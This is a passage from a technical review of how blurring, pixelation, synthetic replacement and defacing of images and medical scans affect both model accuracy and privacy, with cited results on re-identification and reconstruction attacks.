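| Handwriting, pixelation (4 × 4 blocks) | 23.5% | 23.4% | 83.5% |
| Handwriting, DP-Pix (4 × 4 blocks) | 28.3% | 23.8% | 80.9% |
| Handwriting, one flat colour | 5.6% | 5.6% | 22.1% |

Reversal recovered much of what blur had hidden. On licence plates with light blur, software could read 35% of the characters before reversal and 88% after. With heavy blur, the share rose from 26% to 60%. Reversal didn't help against pixelation, because too many different originals produce the same blocks. The discrimination attack worked on both blur and pixelation, because an attacker choosing among only ten digits doesn't need to recover the original picture.

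Faces may be harder to tell apart than ten digits, so these rates don't apply directly to faces. But Fan's result with 40 people shows that pixelation can fail to hide someone's identity when there is a short list of suspects. The tests also leave out clues in the rest of the picture, such as the number on a footballer's shirt.

### Training on altered images

The same table shows that the choice of training images matters. In the column "Read as published", the model was trained on clear digits and tested on altered ones. In the last column, it was trained and tested on altered digits. When both the training and test images were clear, the scores were 98.8% for handwriting and 94.5% for house numbers.

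| Images and filter | Loss if only the test images change | Loss if training images change too |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, light blur | 51.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Handwriting, pixelation (4 × 4 blocks) | 75.3 points | 15.3 points |
| House numbers, light blur | 37.7 points | 10.5 points |
| House numbers, pixelation (4 × 4 blocks) | 68.6 points | 39.4 points |

A model trained on clear digits relies on sharp edges, which blur removes. One trained on blurred digits learns to use what remains, such as the overall shape. The two models may also have differed in design, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. But retraining can't recover information that the filter destroyed. When each house number became one flat colour, the score stayed at 19.6%.

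Here the second model's accuracy is also the attacker's success rate, because the digit is both what the model has to recognize and what the filter is meant to hide. A filter can preserve both accuracy and privacy only if the task needs different information from the attack, as when a model counts pedestrians without identifying them. A privacy test is too lenient if its attacker has trained only on clear images, because real attackers can filter their own images and retrain on them, as Fan's did.

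Sometimes the developer alters the training images but users later submit clear ones. Raynal, Achanta and Humbert (2020), in *Image Obfuscation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, tested this on images of cats and dogs. Their most successful method added noise to each image and blended it with another in a ratio of three to one. Accuracy on 2,000 clear test images fell from 93.35% to 91.30%, as errors rose from 133 to 174. An even blend with the same noise reduced accuracy to 69%, partly because the label of a half-cat, half-dog picture is then random.

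Blending only cats with cats and dogs with dogs raised that to about 82%. For pedestrian matching, *Learnable Privacy-Preserving Anonymization for Pedestrian Images* (2022) reports that training on pairs of clear and blurred images improved results on protected test images. But the model still processed blurred and clear images so differently that the blurred ones couldn't replace the clear ones as a research dataset.

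### Why low similarity is not a guarantee

Many studies measure privacy by how little an altered image resembles the original. A common score is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. Raynal and colleagues compared five such scores with how well 24 volunteers recognised altered pictures. SSIM and a related score, HaarPSI, agreed best with the volunteers' results.

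Software can recover details that people can't see in an altered image. Even an image with very low similarity to the original, such as a photographic negative, can be easy to reverse. When Raynal and colleagues ran standard deblurring software on images they had blurred and blended, the privacy score fell by 43% on average, to below the level they considered safe. Reilly and Fan found the same problem with a method that turns random pixels grey. With a fifth of the pixels grey, an iris recognition system matched 10% of the images to their owners. After the images were smoothed with a simple filter that any attacker could apply, it matched 77%.

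*FedPix* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) used similarity to compare a new method with several DP methods. In the new method, the user's device passes each picture through a small network that shrinks and distorts it, then uploads the result with its label. A server trains the classifier and adjusts the small network so that the pictures stay easy to classify but look less like the originals.

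The researchers plotted accuracy against SSIM, a measure of image similarity, testing FedPix at 12 picture sizes and the other methods, including DP-Pix and LDP-Slicing, at six noise levels. On CIFAR-10, the differential privacy (DP) methods all scored below 36% accuracy, while FedPix scored between 37% and 65%. No other method they tested beat FedPix on both accuracy and similarity, either on CIFAR-10 or on images of blood cells. On images of clothing and handwritten digits, FedPix's advantage depended on the settings.

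Zhao and colleagues state that they did not match the privacy budgets of the methods and that FedPix has no DP guarantee, so their comparison doesn't show that FedPix gives more accuracy for the same privacy. They also tested an attacker who knows exactly how FedPix distorts pictures and trains a network to restore the originals. The restored pictures were much closer to the originals than the uploaded ones were, with SSIM rising from 0.24 to 0.44 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.29 to 0.56 on clothing. They warn that a stronger attacker could recover more.

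With all the CIFAR-10 images at one site, FedPix scored 65.8%, about 13 points below the 78.5% for ordinary federated learning. With ten sites, the gap was only 0.4 points (65.6% against 66.0%), because uneven data across the sites had lowered the ordinary method's accuracy.

### Scrambled images that only a model can read

Some researchers have tried to make images meaningless to people but still usable for training. Learnable image encryption uses a secret key to rearrange or invert the pixels inside small blocks. It deliberately leaves patterns for a network to learn, whereas true encryption hides all useful structure from anyone without the key. Using the same key on every image keeps the remaining patterns consistent, which helps the network learn but also gives an attacker something to exploit.

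Raynal and colleagues shuffled the pixels within each block before blending the images three to one. Blending alone gave 92.75% accuracy on cats and dogs. Shuffling within 4-by-4-pixel blocks lowered accuracy to 88.35%, and 8-by-8 blocks lowered it to 80.45%. They drew a new random order every time, so a fixed order might reduce accuracy less, but it would also be easier to work out.

InstaHide, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2020, blends each private image with several others, some of them public, and then flips the sign of randomly chosen pixel values. The result looks like coloured static. Cao and colleagues report its effect on face recognition, where the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person and guessing scores 50%. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 96.5% on an easy set of photographs and from 97.9% to 79.6% on a set with large age differences.

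Despite that loss of accuracy, the method gave little privacy. Carlini and colleagues soon recovered nearly perfect copies of the private images. Flipping a value's sign leaves its size unchanged, so the flips hid less than they seemed to. Each private image also went into many blends, so an attacker who could tell which blends shared an image could combine them to separate it from the other images.

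Raynal and colleagues had argued that finding such blends in their scheme would take an impractical number of comparisons. The attack on InstaHide makes that argument much less convincing, although the Raynal scheme also adds noise, which could make the images harder to separate.

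## Experiments that hide faces and bodies in photographs and video

Blurring or scrambling a whole picture also damages the parts that show nobody. Many developers therefore alter only the people, which barely affects models that recognise cars or dogs. A model that detects people usually still works when the hidden faces are small, but it can fail almost completely if it is trained on images with whole bodies hidden. Replacing people with synthetic ones recovers some of the lost accuracy, but recognition software can still identify some of the original people.

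### Finding people, then altering them

The software first has to find each person, either by drawing a rectangle around the face or by tracing the outline of the body. Automatic detectors make mistakes, and anonymisers in everyday use leave some people visible. Researchers often use outlines that people drew or checked by hand instead, so their results show only the effect of the alteration.

The software then masks the region with a flat colour, blurs it or replaces it with a synthetic face or body. Some generators erase the region and draw a new person in the gap, a method called inpainting. Others alter the original face, which preserves more of the expression but may also preserve some of the identity.

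Altering training images can harm a model by removing information it needs. A model can't easily learn to recognise a harmonica if a blur covers the player's mouth. The model can also learn to rely on the alteration itself. If everyone in the training images has a grey rectangle for a face, a detector may learn to look for grey rectangles and then overlook people whose faces are visible. Even without such a shortcut, a mismatch between training and test images can lower accuracy, as it did with the altered digits.

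Altering the test images in the same way can hide these last two problems, because a detector that looks for grey rectangles will then find rectangles there too. The most informative experiments for self-driving cars and street cameras train on altered images and test on unaltered ones, since these systems will be used on real people.

### Objects that appear alongside people

Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are kinds of people, but many pictures in the other categories also include people, such as someone walking a dog or sitting in a barber's chair. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran Amazon's face detector, paid online workers to correct its results, and found 562,626 faces in 17% of ImageNet's 1.4 million images. In 500 images from ten categories with many people, the detector missed 43 faces, and 19 were still missing after the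 corrections.

They then trained 15 kinds of network on the original images, on images with blurred faces and on images with grey rectangles over the faces. They repeated each run three times and tested each network on the same kind of images it was trained on. Their main score was top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the network's five best guesses. It averaged 89.1% with the original images, 88.6% with blurred faces and 88.4% with grey rectangles.

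Accuracy fell much more for objects worn or held near the face. Blurring faces lowered top-5 accuracy by 8.7 percentage points for masks, 8.9 for harmonicas and 6.0 for snorkels. Faces covered between 25% and 31% of the area of these objects. Across all 1,000 categories, the loss tended to grow with this overlap, though the correlation was moderate (0.46).

Some large changes in accuracy had little to do with faces. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-ranked label, fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although most of these pictures contain no human face. The two breeds look so alike that the choice between them was close to arbitrary. Top-5 accuracy barely changed for either breed, so a large loss in a single category isn't always caused by privacy protection.

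Yang and colleagues also trained networks on images with the faces blurred and tested them on the originals. Top-5 accuracy fell by only 0.67 points on average, which is unsurprising because 83% of the images in the collection contain no face.

Hiding people affects accuracy on vehicles even less. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) hid whole bodies in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and trained a model to outline everything except pedestrians. Accuracy didn't fall for cars, buses, trucks, trains or motorcycles. It did fall for bicycles and their riders, probably because the hidden bodies overlapped them. A developer who only wants to count cars can therefore hide every pedestrian with little loss of accuracy.

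### Detecting whole people

Hukkelås and Lindseth also measured how altering images of people affects models that must recognize people. They trained models on altered images from three collections and tested them on original images, averaging three runs. In the street scenes of Cityscapes and BDD100K, the model had to outline each person. In the everyday photographs of COCO, it had to locate body keypoints such as eyes, elbows and knees. For replacement, they used the inpainting software introduced in *DeepPrivacy2* (2022). The table gives average precision (AP) on a scale from 0 to 100.

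| Altered region and method | Cityscapes, outlining people | BDD100K, outlining people | COCO, body keypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 32.0 | 65.2 |
| Face, blur | 34.9 | 31.7 | 53.5 |
| Face, mask | 34.9 | 31.4 | 52.0 |
| Face, replacement | 35.0 | 31.6 | 60.6 |
| Body, blur | 2.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Body, mask | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Body, replacement | 20.3 | 12.8 | 15.6 |

Hiding faces made almost no difference to accuracy in the street scenes, but it also altered few of the people. The face detector found a face for 25% of the people in Cityscapes and only 7% of those in BDD100K, compared with 64% in COCO. The people it missed in the street scenes, who were left unaltered, were mostly too far away or facing in another direction.

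Models trained on images with whole bodies blurred or masked were nearly useless for finding people. Masked bodies kept their outlines, but the models had learned to recognize grey or blurred silhouettes, and the people in the test images didn't look like that.

Replacement did much better, but the score on Cityscapes still fell from 35.0 to 20.3. The generator receives only a small crop around each person, so it may draw a brightly lit figure in a dark street. Adjusting the colours to match the original crop raised the score to 21.5. The generator also needs the person's pose, and the pose software failed on 14.5% of the people in BDD100K, compared with 4.2% in Cityscapes.

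Much of the accuracy loss came from replacing small bodies. The generator draws people at 288 by 160 pixels, and shrinking the result to fit a distant pedestrian can leave visible flaws. When Hukkelås and Lindseth left people smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels unaltered, the BDD100K score rose from 12.8 to 19.9 and the Cityscapes score from 20.3 to 23.4. This gives those people no protection. They may be hard to recognise at that size, but the experiment didn't test this.

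Newer generators may preserve more accuracy. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) replaced people in images with ones generated by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. A person detector trained on these images did as well as one trained on the originals, but it did worse when trained on images with DeepPrivacy2's replacements.

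In *R-LiViT*, the most recent street experiment, Mirlach, Wan and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic at three German junctions from a height of 4.5 metres. They found every visible face, licence plate and other identifying mark by hand and blurred them. They trained three detectors on the original or the blurred images and tested them all on original images. Each figure is the average of three runs.

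| Detector | Person AP, original training images | Person AP, blurred training images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.65 | 37.55 | −0.10 |
| YOLOv8 | 34.59 | 34.67 | +0.08 |
| RT-DETR | 31.88 | 31.29 | −0.59 |

None of these differences is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. RT-DETR's score for vehicles was also almost the same, at 33.16 with original images and 33.13 with blurred ones. Mirlach and colleagues conclude that anonymisation doesn't affect the detectors' performance.

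That conclusion holds for their cameras, but the test was easy. They blurred 5,122 regions, including plates and advertisements, in images with about 21,000 labelled people, so at most a quarter of the people had a blurred face. All three detectors had also been trained on unaltered images of people in COCO before they were given any blurred ones. A detector trained from scratch on close-up photographs could lose more accuracy.

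### Locating joints and recognising actions

Body keypoints include the eyes, nose and ears, so hiding the face removes part of what the model has to find. In COCO, blurring faces lowered the keypoint score by 11.7 points and masking them lowered it by 13.2. But the score for drawing a box around the whole person also fell, by 5.4 and 5.8 points. Hukkelås and Lindseth think the models had learned to associate blur or grey patches with people. They saw a similar drop in a model trained to outline objects in COCO, which suggests that the size and frequency of faces in the dataset caused the problem, rather than the keypoint task.

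Replacing the faces reduced the keypoint loss to 4.6 points. Some loss remained because the generator wasn't given the positions of the original eyes and nose, so the new ones often didn't match the labels. It also produced every face at 128 by 128 pixels, and these looked artificial when stretched to fit larger faces. A sharper generator for large faces recovered only 0.2 points.

The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. In a comparison of face filters, Mahloujifar and colleagues found that blur lowered body-pose accuracy by only 1.8 points. The strength of the blur, the way they detected faces and the training method may all have affected this result.

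Studies also disagree about whether larger networks cope better with altered images. Zhou and Beyerer, and later Lee and You, found that they do, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher, 2026). On COCO, Hukkelås and Lindseth found the opposite, possibly because a larger network is also better at learning the flaws in synthetic faces.

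A hospital or company may also receive images that someone has already altered and run them through a model trained on clear ones. Chen and colleagues report that Stenger, Busse and colleagues tested this on COCO. They varied the anonymization method, its strength and the region altered, from the outline of the face to the entire image, without retraining the models. DeepPrivacy2 and the traditional filters significantly reduced accuracy, especially for outlining people and finding keypoints. A newer diffusion method that changes the original face instead of erasing it preserved the most accuracy.

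Action recognition depends on the body, but also on objects and surroundings. For his bachelor's thesis, *Through the PRISM*, Nizielski (2026) altered the head, arms, legs, full body or background in short video clips. He blurred, pixelated or masked each region at three strengths, which gave 45 combinations. He then tested one model on naming the action and three others on detecting private attributes such as gender, skin colour and nudity.

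The choice of region mattered most. Hiding the full body reduced the leakage of private attributes most consistently, but caused one of the largest losses in accuracy. Hiding the background was the worst choice, because it lowered accuracy and protected almost nothing. For example, a model may need to see a trampoline to recognise jumping, but the trampoline doesn't reveal the jumper's gender. Altering arms or legs had little effect on accuracy or leakage. Pixelating the head at medium strength gave the best balance between accuracy and privacy.

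Strengthening a filter tended to lower accuracy more than it lowered leakage. Nizielski also found that pixelating the full body could reduce leakage as much as STPrivacy and RAPrivacy, two systems that learn how to alter the whole video. A simple filter applied to the right part of the image may therefore protect these attributes as well as a more complex system, although the thesis didn't test whether someone could identify the people in the clips.

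### Finding faces and searching for similar pictures

Face detectors trained on altered images are especially likely to learn the alteration instead of the face, because the altered region is what they have to find. Leibl (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Approaches to Face De-Identification with Data Utility Preservation*, warns that a detector trained on heavily pixelated faces may become better at finding blocks of pixels than real faces. He developed two replacement methods for different purposes.

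His first method, DetailedPrivacy, preserves expression, pose and gaze, but it needs precise facial landmarks and works only on fairly large faces with little covering them. The landmarks also weaken its privacy protection. StablePrivacy doesn't need them, so it can replace small or partly hidden faces and change them more. Among the methods Leibl compared, StablePrivacy produced the best images for training face detectors. A detector needs to learn what faces look like in general, so preserving each person's exact expression would add privacy risk without much benefit.

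Hiding faces in the images used to pretrain a network may reduce accuracy less if the network is later trained on clear faces. Yang and colleagues pretrained eight networks on ImageNet with blurred faces, then adapted them to recognise attributes such as smiles and glasses in 5,000 clear portraits. Six did as well as or better than the same networks pretrained on clear faces, while the other two scored 3.1 and 4.8 points lower. The networks could evidently learn about faces from the clear portraits. This is reassuring for blurring faces in public pretraining data, but it doesn't help developers who must also hide the faces in their own portrait data.

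Image search is a different problem because there may be no single right answer. The Baden-Württemberg criminal police use a system that retrieves documents resembling one under investigation, and privacy law requires them to anonymise closed cases. To test how far anonymisation changes the results, Chen and colleagues took the top 5% of images that the original system returned for each query and measured how well a system searching an anonymised archive reproduced that list.

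On celebrity portraits, the agreement score was 73.2% when faces were pixelated, 67.3% when they were blurred and 31.0% when they were masked. On the police documents, where the researchers hid all detected text and barcodes as well as faces, the scores were 65.7% with pixelation, 50.8% with blurring and 43.2% with masking. The results don't show how many useful matches an investigator would miss, since a different list of matches can be just as useful.

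The study's retraining result has the same problem. Training the model only on blurred portraits lowered agreement from 67.3% to 23.8%, but the original model had produced the reference list, so it had an advantage over any new model. On a task with true labels, telling men from women in blurred portraits, the retrained model was 93.4% accurate, compared with 89.9% for the original. The study gives no accuracy for clear portraits, so these figures don't show how much the blur reduced accuracy.

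Keeping the numerical description of each original image would leave the search results unchanged. However, Chen and colleagues say it is unclear whether privacy law permits this, and an attacker might reconstruct private details from the descriptions.

### Expression, gaze and re-identification

Software that studies emotions or attention relies on facial expression and gaze. Masking removes both, so replacing the face can help most in these applications, but they are also where keeping images useful conflicts most directly with hiding identity. Celona, Bianco and Schettini (2026), in *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism*, ran an emotion classifier on celebrity portraits before and after replacement. The classifier's output was the same for 51% of the faces with DeepPrivacy2 and 75% with their own method, the best of the nine.

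Most of the improvement came from giving the generator more information about the original face. DeepPrivacy, the older software they built on, used seven landmarks on the head and shoulders and preserved the predicted emotion in 53% of cases. With 68 facial landmarks, the share rose to 72%. Some agreement would occur by chance because many celebrities smile for the camera, and the classifier's original prediction may also be wrong. A researcher studying emotions would still expect a different prediction for at least a quarter of the faces.

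Skin tone and lighting can change too. On the measure Celona and colleagues used, DeepPrivacy2 changed skin colour about twice as much as the best method. Hukkelås and Lindseth list matching the demographic make-up of the original people as an unsolved problem. If a generator tends to replace older people with younger ones, a model that uses its pictures could be trained on too few older faces. An average score alone would probably not reveal this.

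*NullFace* (Kung, Varanka and colleagues, 2025) measured both how well replacement preserves the face and the re-identification rate. This rate is the share of altered faces that recognition software matches to the right original. The tests used 4,852 portraits from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs, and 4,722 from FFHQ, a more varied set. The table shows the results for one recogniser, AdaFace. The gaze and pose errors are for CelebA-HQ, and lower is better for every number.

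| Replacement method | Re-identified, CelebA-HQ | Re-identified, FFHQ | Gaze error | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NullFace | 0.21% | 0.34% | 0.165 | 0.053 |
| FAMS | 3.13% | 14.15% | 0.164 | 0.053 |
| FALCO | 0.10% | Not reported | 0.277 | 0.088 |
| LDFA | 10.28% | 11.15% | 0.260 | 0.092 |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 0.84% | 1.88% | 0.262 | 0.161 |

A realistic new face does not guarantee privacy. The recogniser matched about 500 of the 4,852 celebrities after LDFA had replaced their faces, but only about ten after NullFace had. LDFA also changed gaze and pose more than NullFace did, so a method that protects privacy less can also distort the image more.

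NullFace works backwards from a photograph to random noise that a diffusion model could have turned into that photograph. It then generates the picture again while steering away from the original identity. Kung and colleagues compared it with inpainting on 1,000 faces from each collection. On FFHQ, AdaFace identified one person after inpainting and five after NullFace. But inpainting increased the gaze error from 0.237 to 0.339 and more than doubled the pose error. Researchers studying where people look might reasonably accept NullFace's slightly higher risk of identification.

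The method can also leave part of a face unchanged. In one example, Kung and colleagues kept the acne on a patient's cheeks and replaced the rest of the face so that doctors could share the picture. They didn't test whether the replacement would change a diagnostic model's output.

Stenger and colleagues found a similar conflict between accuracy and privacy. FAMS, the diffusion method that preserved the most accuracy in their tests, hid identity less well than DeepPrivacy2. Even with DeepPrivacy2, the risk of re-identification was 22 times that of random guessing. In a search among 1,000 people, that would mean finding the right person about 2.2% of the time instead of 0.1%. Masking the outline of the face gave the strongest protection.

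That last result is a little surprising, because Hukkelås and Lindseth argue that DeepPrivacy2 should protect about as well as masking, since its generator is given no image of the face it replaces. Hair, ears and head shape outside the erased region may still help a recogniser identify the person, especially if it has a plausible face to compare instead of a grey patch.

Most studies measured either task performance or privacy protection, but not both. Yang and colleagues, Hukkelås and Lindseth, Mirlach and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues measured the effect on the task but didn't test whether anyone could still identify the people. Kung and colleagues measured re-identification but trained no detector on their pictures, so their gaze and pose errors are only a proxy for accuracy. Leibl and Stenger and colleagues tested both whether people could be recognized and how well models performed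 a task.

Privacy scores can also conflict. Celona and colleagues used a recogniser to measure the similarity between the original and altered faces, and didn't give a re-identification rate for each method. By their measure, FALCO was the worst of nine methods at hiding identity, but it had the lowest re-identification rate on CelebA-HQ in tests by Kung and colleagues. The two teams may have used different settings. Results also depend on the recogniser. For FAMS on FFHQ, the recogniser AdaFace identified 14.2% of the people, while FaceNet identified 5.6%.

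As with blur and pixelation, an attacker who retrains a recogniser on altered faces could identify people more often than these rates suggest. An attacker could also identify someone whose face is completely hidden by their clothing, body shape or, in video, the way they walk.

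## Experiments that remove identifying features from medical scans

Hospitals and research projects usually delete the name, birth date and patient number from a scan before they share it, but the image can still identify the patient. Software can remove some of the identifying features, most often the face in a head scan. Removing them usually shifts average brain measurements by less than about 3%, but a few shift by as much as 11%, and some analyses fail outright. Face recognition can still match some of the altered scans to the right person.

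### Matching a scan to a person

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the head records the skin as well as the brain, so ordinary 3D software can turn the scan into a picture of the face. In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (2019), Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues photographed 84 volunteers who had recently had a brain scan. Microsoft's face recognition software matched the photographs of 70 volunteers (83%) to the right scan. Two years later, the same group repeated the test with updated software and 157 volunteers, and the rate rose to 97%.

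The attacker in these tests already knows that someone took part in a study and looks for that person's scan among the others. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* notes that it is much harder to start with an unknown scan and search the whole population for its owner. *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants* (Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft has also begun to restrict its face recognition service, although free alternatives exist.

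An attacker who has another scan of the same person doesn't need the face to identify them. In *Automatic Personal Identification Using a Single MRI Slice*, software compared one slice of a head scan with scans of 5,770 people and ranked the right person first for 107 of 112 people. Slices through the sinuses beside the nose worked best. Chest X-rays can also identify people. Packhäuser and colleagues trained a network to match X-rays from the same patient, and it reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 97.6% on two collections that weren't used in training. When they used a network to search the original collection for the image most similar to a given X-ray, the result came from the same patient 99.6% of the time.

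### Cutting away, blurring or replacing the face

Most defacing tools find the face by aligning the scan with a standard head on which someone has already marked the face, then copying the marking onto the scan. Three common ones, mri_deface, PyDeface and fsl_deface, delete everything in the marked region, and fsl_deface also deletes the ears. QuickShear instead calculates a flat plane between the brain and the face and deletes everything in front of it.

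Another tool, mask_face, blurs and deforms the surface of the face. *Impact of defacing on automated brain atrophy estimation* (Rubbert, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) left it out of the comparison because other researchers had shown that a neural network could reverse its changes. Two other tools, afni_refacer and mri_reface, replace the face with an average one. The average face in mri_reface comes from scans of 177 people. This tool also cleans up the image of the air around the head, where movement during the scan can leave a faint copy of the eyes or nose.

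These tools are supposed to leave the brain untouched, but measurements of the brain can change even when they do. Brain-measuring software aligns each scan with a standard head and may classify a spot as grey matter partly by comparing it with the rest of the image. A missing face can disrupt both steps. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2021), in *Changing the face of neuroimaging research*, found some of the largest changes in structures deep inside the brain, far from anything the tools had altered.

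### Brain measurements before and after defacing

de Sitter, Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Facing privacy in neuroimaging*, ran QuickShear, mask_face and mri_deface on scans of 110 people from an Alzheimer's study, 70 people with multiple sclerosis and 84 with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They then measured brain volume, lesions and tumours with the usual software for each. The brain-volume software handled every defaced scan. The lesion software failed on 13 of 70 scans after mri_deface, and the tumour software failed on 14 of 82 after QuickShear. On unaltered scans, the failure rate was at most 2%.

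When the software worked, measured brain volume typically changed by less than 1%, but measured tumour volume changed more. The median tumour measured 34.8 millilitres before defacing, and the median change was a loss of 1.3 to 3.3 millilitres, depending on the defacing tool. One patient's tumour appeared to shrink from 70.0 to 22.9 millilitres after QuickShear. Running the same software twice on ten unaltered scans gave almost identical volumes, so the software's own inconsistency doesn't explain these changes.

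Schwarz and colleagues (2021) tested four defacing tools on 300 scans from ADNI, a large Alzheimer's study that shares its images with other researchers. Total brain volume changed by less than 1% on average. Nearly all regional averages changed by less than 3.3%, but the frontal pole, at the front of the brain, changed by up to 6.75%. With one measuring program, the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, measured 6–11% larger after defacing.

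The researchers compared these changes with the differences between two scans of the same person, using 117 people who had been scanned twice in a row. Measurements generally differed more between the two scans than before and after defacing. This is a lenient standard, however, because a second scan is a new image with new noise, while defacing should leave every point in the brain unchanged.

Rubbert and colleagues made a similar comparison in 268 people with Alzheimer's disease. Their software scores how much each point in the grey matter differs from that of healthy people of the same age and sex. Between two scans from the same session, the scores differed by 0.28 standard deviations on average. The table shows the corresponding change after defacing, separately for standard scans and for faster "accelerated" ones. The last two columns show the re-identification rate and running time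 from the 2021 study by Schwarz and colleagues.

| Tool | Change in score, standard scans | Change in score, fast scans | Failures in 268 scans | Volunteers matched to their scan | Minutes per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mri_deface | 0.20 | 0.30 | 62 | 33% | 5 |
| PyDeface | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0 | 38% | 2 |
| fsl_deface | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0 | 28% | 2 |
| mri_reface | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 | 30% | 52 |

Rubbert and colleagues conclude that only PyDeface had a negligible effect on their measurements, but it also gave the weakest protection of the four. Some individual scores changed much more than the averages. After mri_reface, the score of one fast scan changed by 2.23, about eight times the usual difference between repeat scans, although the defaced image showed no obvious error. Replacing the face can also change scores more than deleting it. The other replacement tool, afni_refacer, changed the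 scores of standard scans by 0.45 on average, more than any tool in the table.

### Who can still be recognised

The match rates in the table are for a skilled attacker, who fills the hole in the scan with an average face before running face recognition. Without that step, the software matched 3% of people after fsl_deface and 10% after mri_deface or PyDeface, mostly because it couldn't find a face. A scan processed with mri_reface always contains a complete face, so even an unskilled attacker could achieve the table's 30% match rate for that tool. Random guessing would match one person in 157, or 0.6%.

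Newer software protects privacy better. In *Comparing de-facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface according to privacy protection*, Schwarz, Prakaashana and colleagues (2025) tested 207 people. They matched 98.1% of them to their unaltered scans, 11.6% to scans altered by MiDeFace and 8.2% to scans altered by a later version of mri_reface. Both tools had small effects on brain measurements. The same group developed mri_reface, so a test by independent researchers would be more convincing.

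A tool may also leave much of the face in place. Reviewers for *DefaceQA* judged that mri_deface had adequately defaced only about 5% of scans by a strict standard and 20% by a lenient one. PyDeface had the highest success rate. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026) still classes defaced head scans as "distinctive", one step below "identifiable", partly because ears and teeth remain visible and some methods can reconstruct a missing face.

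### Newer models and CT scans

Most of this research concerns older software that measures the brain on MRI. In *Balancing privacy and performance*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested deep-learning models on 400 MRI and 200 computed tomography (CT) scans. Depending on the dataset, QuickShear left facial features visible in 14–19% of scans and damaged other anatomy in 5–8%. PyDeface left facial features visible in 5–10% and damaged other anatomy in 3–4%. The researchers saw neither problem with mri_reface, but they checked by eye and didn't try face recognition.

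One model in the study outlined the brain's fluid-filled spaces, and its Dice score fell from 0.98 on the original scans to 0.95 after defacing with mri_reface, 0.91 with PyDeface and 0.90 with QuickShear. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also became less accurate on questions about brain tumours. When radiologists chose which slices to show, the share of correct answers fell from 55.9% to 55.1% with mri_reface and 50.3% with QuickShear. When software chose the slices, the share fell from 38.8% to 34.7% with mri_reface and 28.4% with QuickShear. Much of the loss in accuracy may therefore have come from the software picking worse slices from defaced scans.

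Wang and colleagues' last test used a model that writes reports on emergency CT scans. They conclude that mri_reface kept the reports within 3–5% of their original quality, but the evidence is mixed. A score based on phrases shared between the model's reports and the real ones fell only from 0.12 to 0.11. But three physicians rated the reports 4.75 out of 6 on average with the original scans and 2.35 with mri_reface. If those ratings are right, the reports became much less useful to a doctor. However, one physician gave every report from the original scans a 5, which is odd for 200 different patients, so the size of the drop is doubtful.

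In radiotherapy, doctors need outlines of the organs near a tumour to limit the radiation those organs receive. Ammar, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of different deface algorithms on deep learning segmentation software*, ran commercial outlining software on 50 head-and-neck CT scans before and after defacing. The two outlines of the mouth overlapped with a median Dice score of 0.79 after mri_reface and 0.91 after DeIdentifier, a commercial tool that alters less of the head. For the brain, spinal cord and other organs away from the face, the score was usually above 0.9. The estimated peak dose to any organ changed by at most 34 centigray, small compared with the thousands of centigray in a typical course of treatment. The same company makes DeIdentifier and the outlining software, which may have favoured DeIdentifier.

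A defacing tool designed for radiotherapy scans can preserve the organs and tumour regions that researchers need. O'Sullivan-Steben, Galarneau and Kildea (2025) built such a tool in *Development of a defacing algorithm to protect the privacy* and tested it on 829 CT scans. For 70 patients, they tried to match faces from two scans taken at different times. Defacing reduced the match rate from 97% to 4%.

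### When a small change matters

The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, shrinks by about 2–4% a year in people with Alzheimer's disease. Suppose a study compares an unaltered first scan with a defaced second one, and defacing makes the hippocampus look 1% smaller. The patient would appear to have lost an extra three to six months' worth of tissue. Adding patients reduces random errors in the average but doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. If the study defaces both scans with the same tool, most of that error should cancel out.

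The same problem arises when hospitals pool their scans. With one measuring program, fsl_deface made the frontal pole look 4.5–5% larger on average. If one hospital used fsl_deface and another shared unaltered scans, researchers could mistake this effect for a difference between the hospitals' patients. Defacing can also affect which scans enter a study, because it biases people's judgements of scan quality, according to *Removing facial features from structural MRI images biases visual quality assessment*.

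ADNI avoids differences between sites by having one centre deface all the scans that need it. *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4* (Schwarz, Tosun and colleagues, 2025) describes how ADNI's experts tried four tools on 183 scans. They chose mri_reface, mainly because it did not alter the brain in any of the images. In a second test on 100 participants, the average change in a measure of brain shrinkage was below 0.05%. Trained analysts still check every defaced image and reprocess any that have problems.

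Such checks matter most for patients whose heads differ from the standard one. Russell, Rafii and colleagues (2026), in *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans of adults*, tested mri_reface on adults with Down syndrome, who tend to have differently shaped faces and skulls. The tool altered brain tissue in 2 of their 39 scans and in none of the 78 control scans. That difference could be chance, and adjusting one setting fixed both scans. In the remaining 37 people, defacing had no statistically significant effect on brain measurements after the researchers corrected for the many regions they tested. The best single measurement for telling the two groups apart had an AUROC of 95.2% before defacing and 94.7% after.

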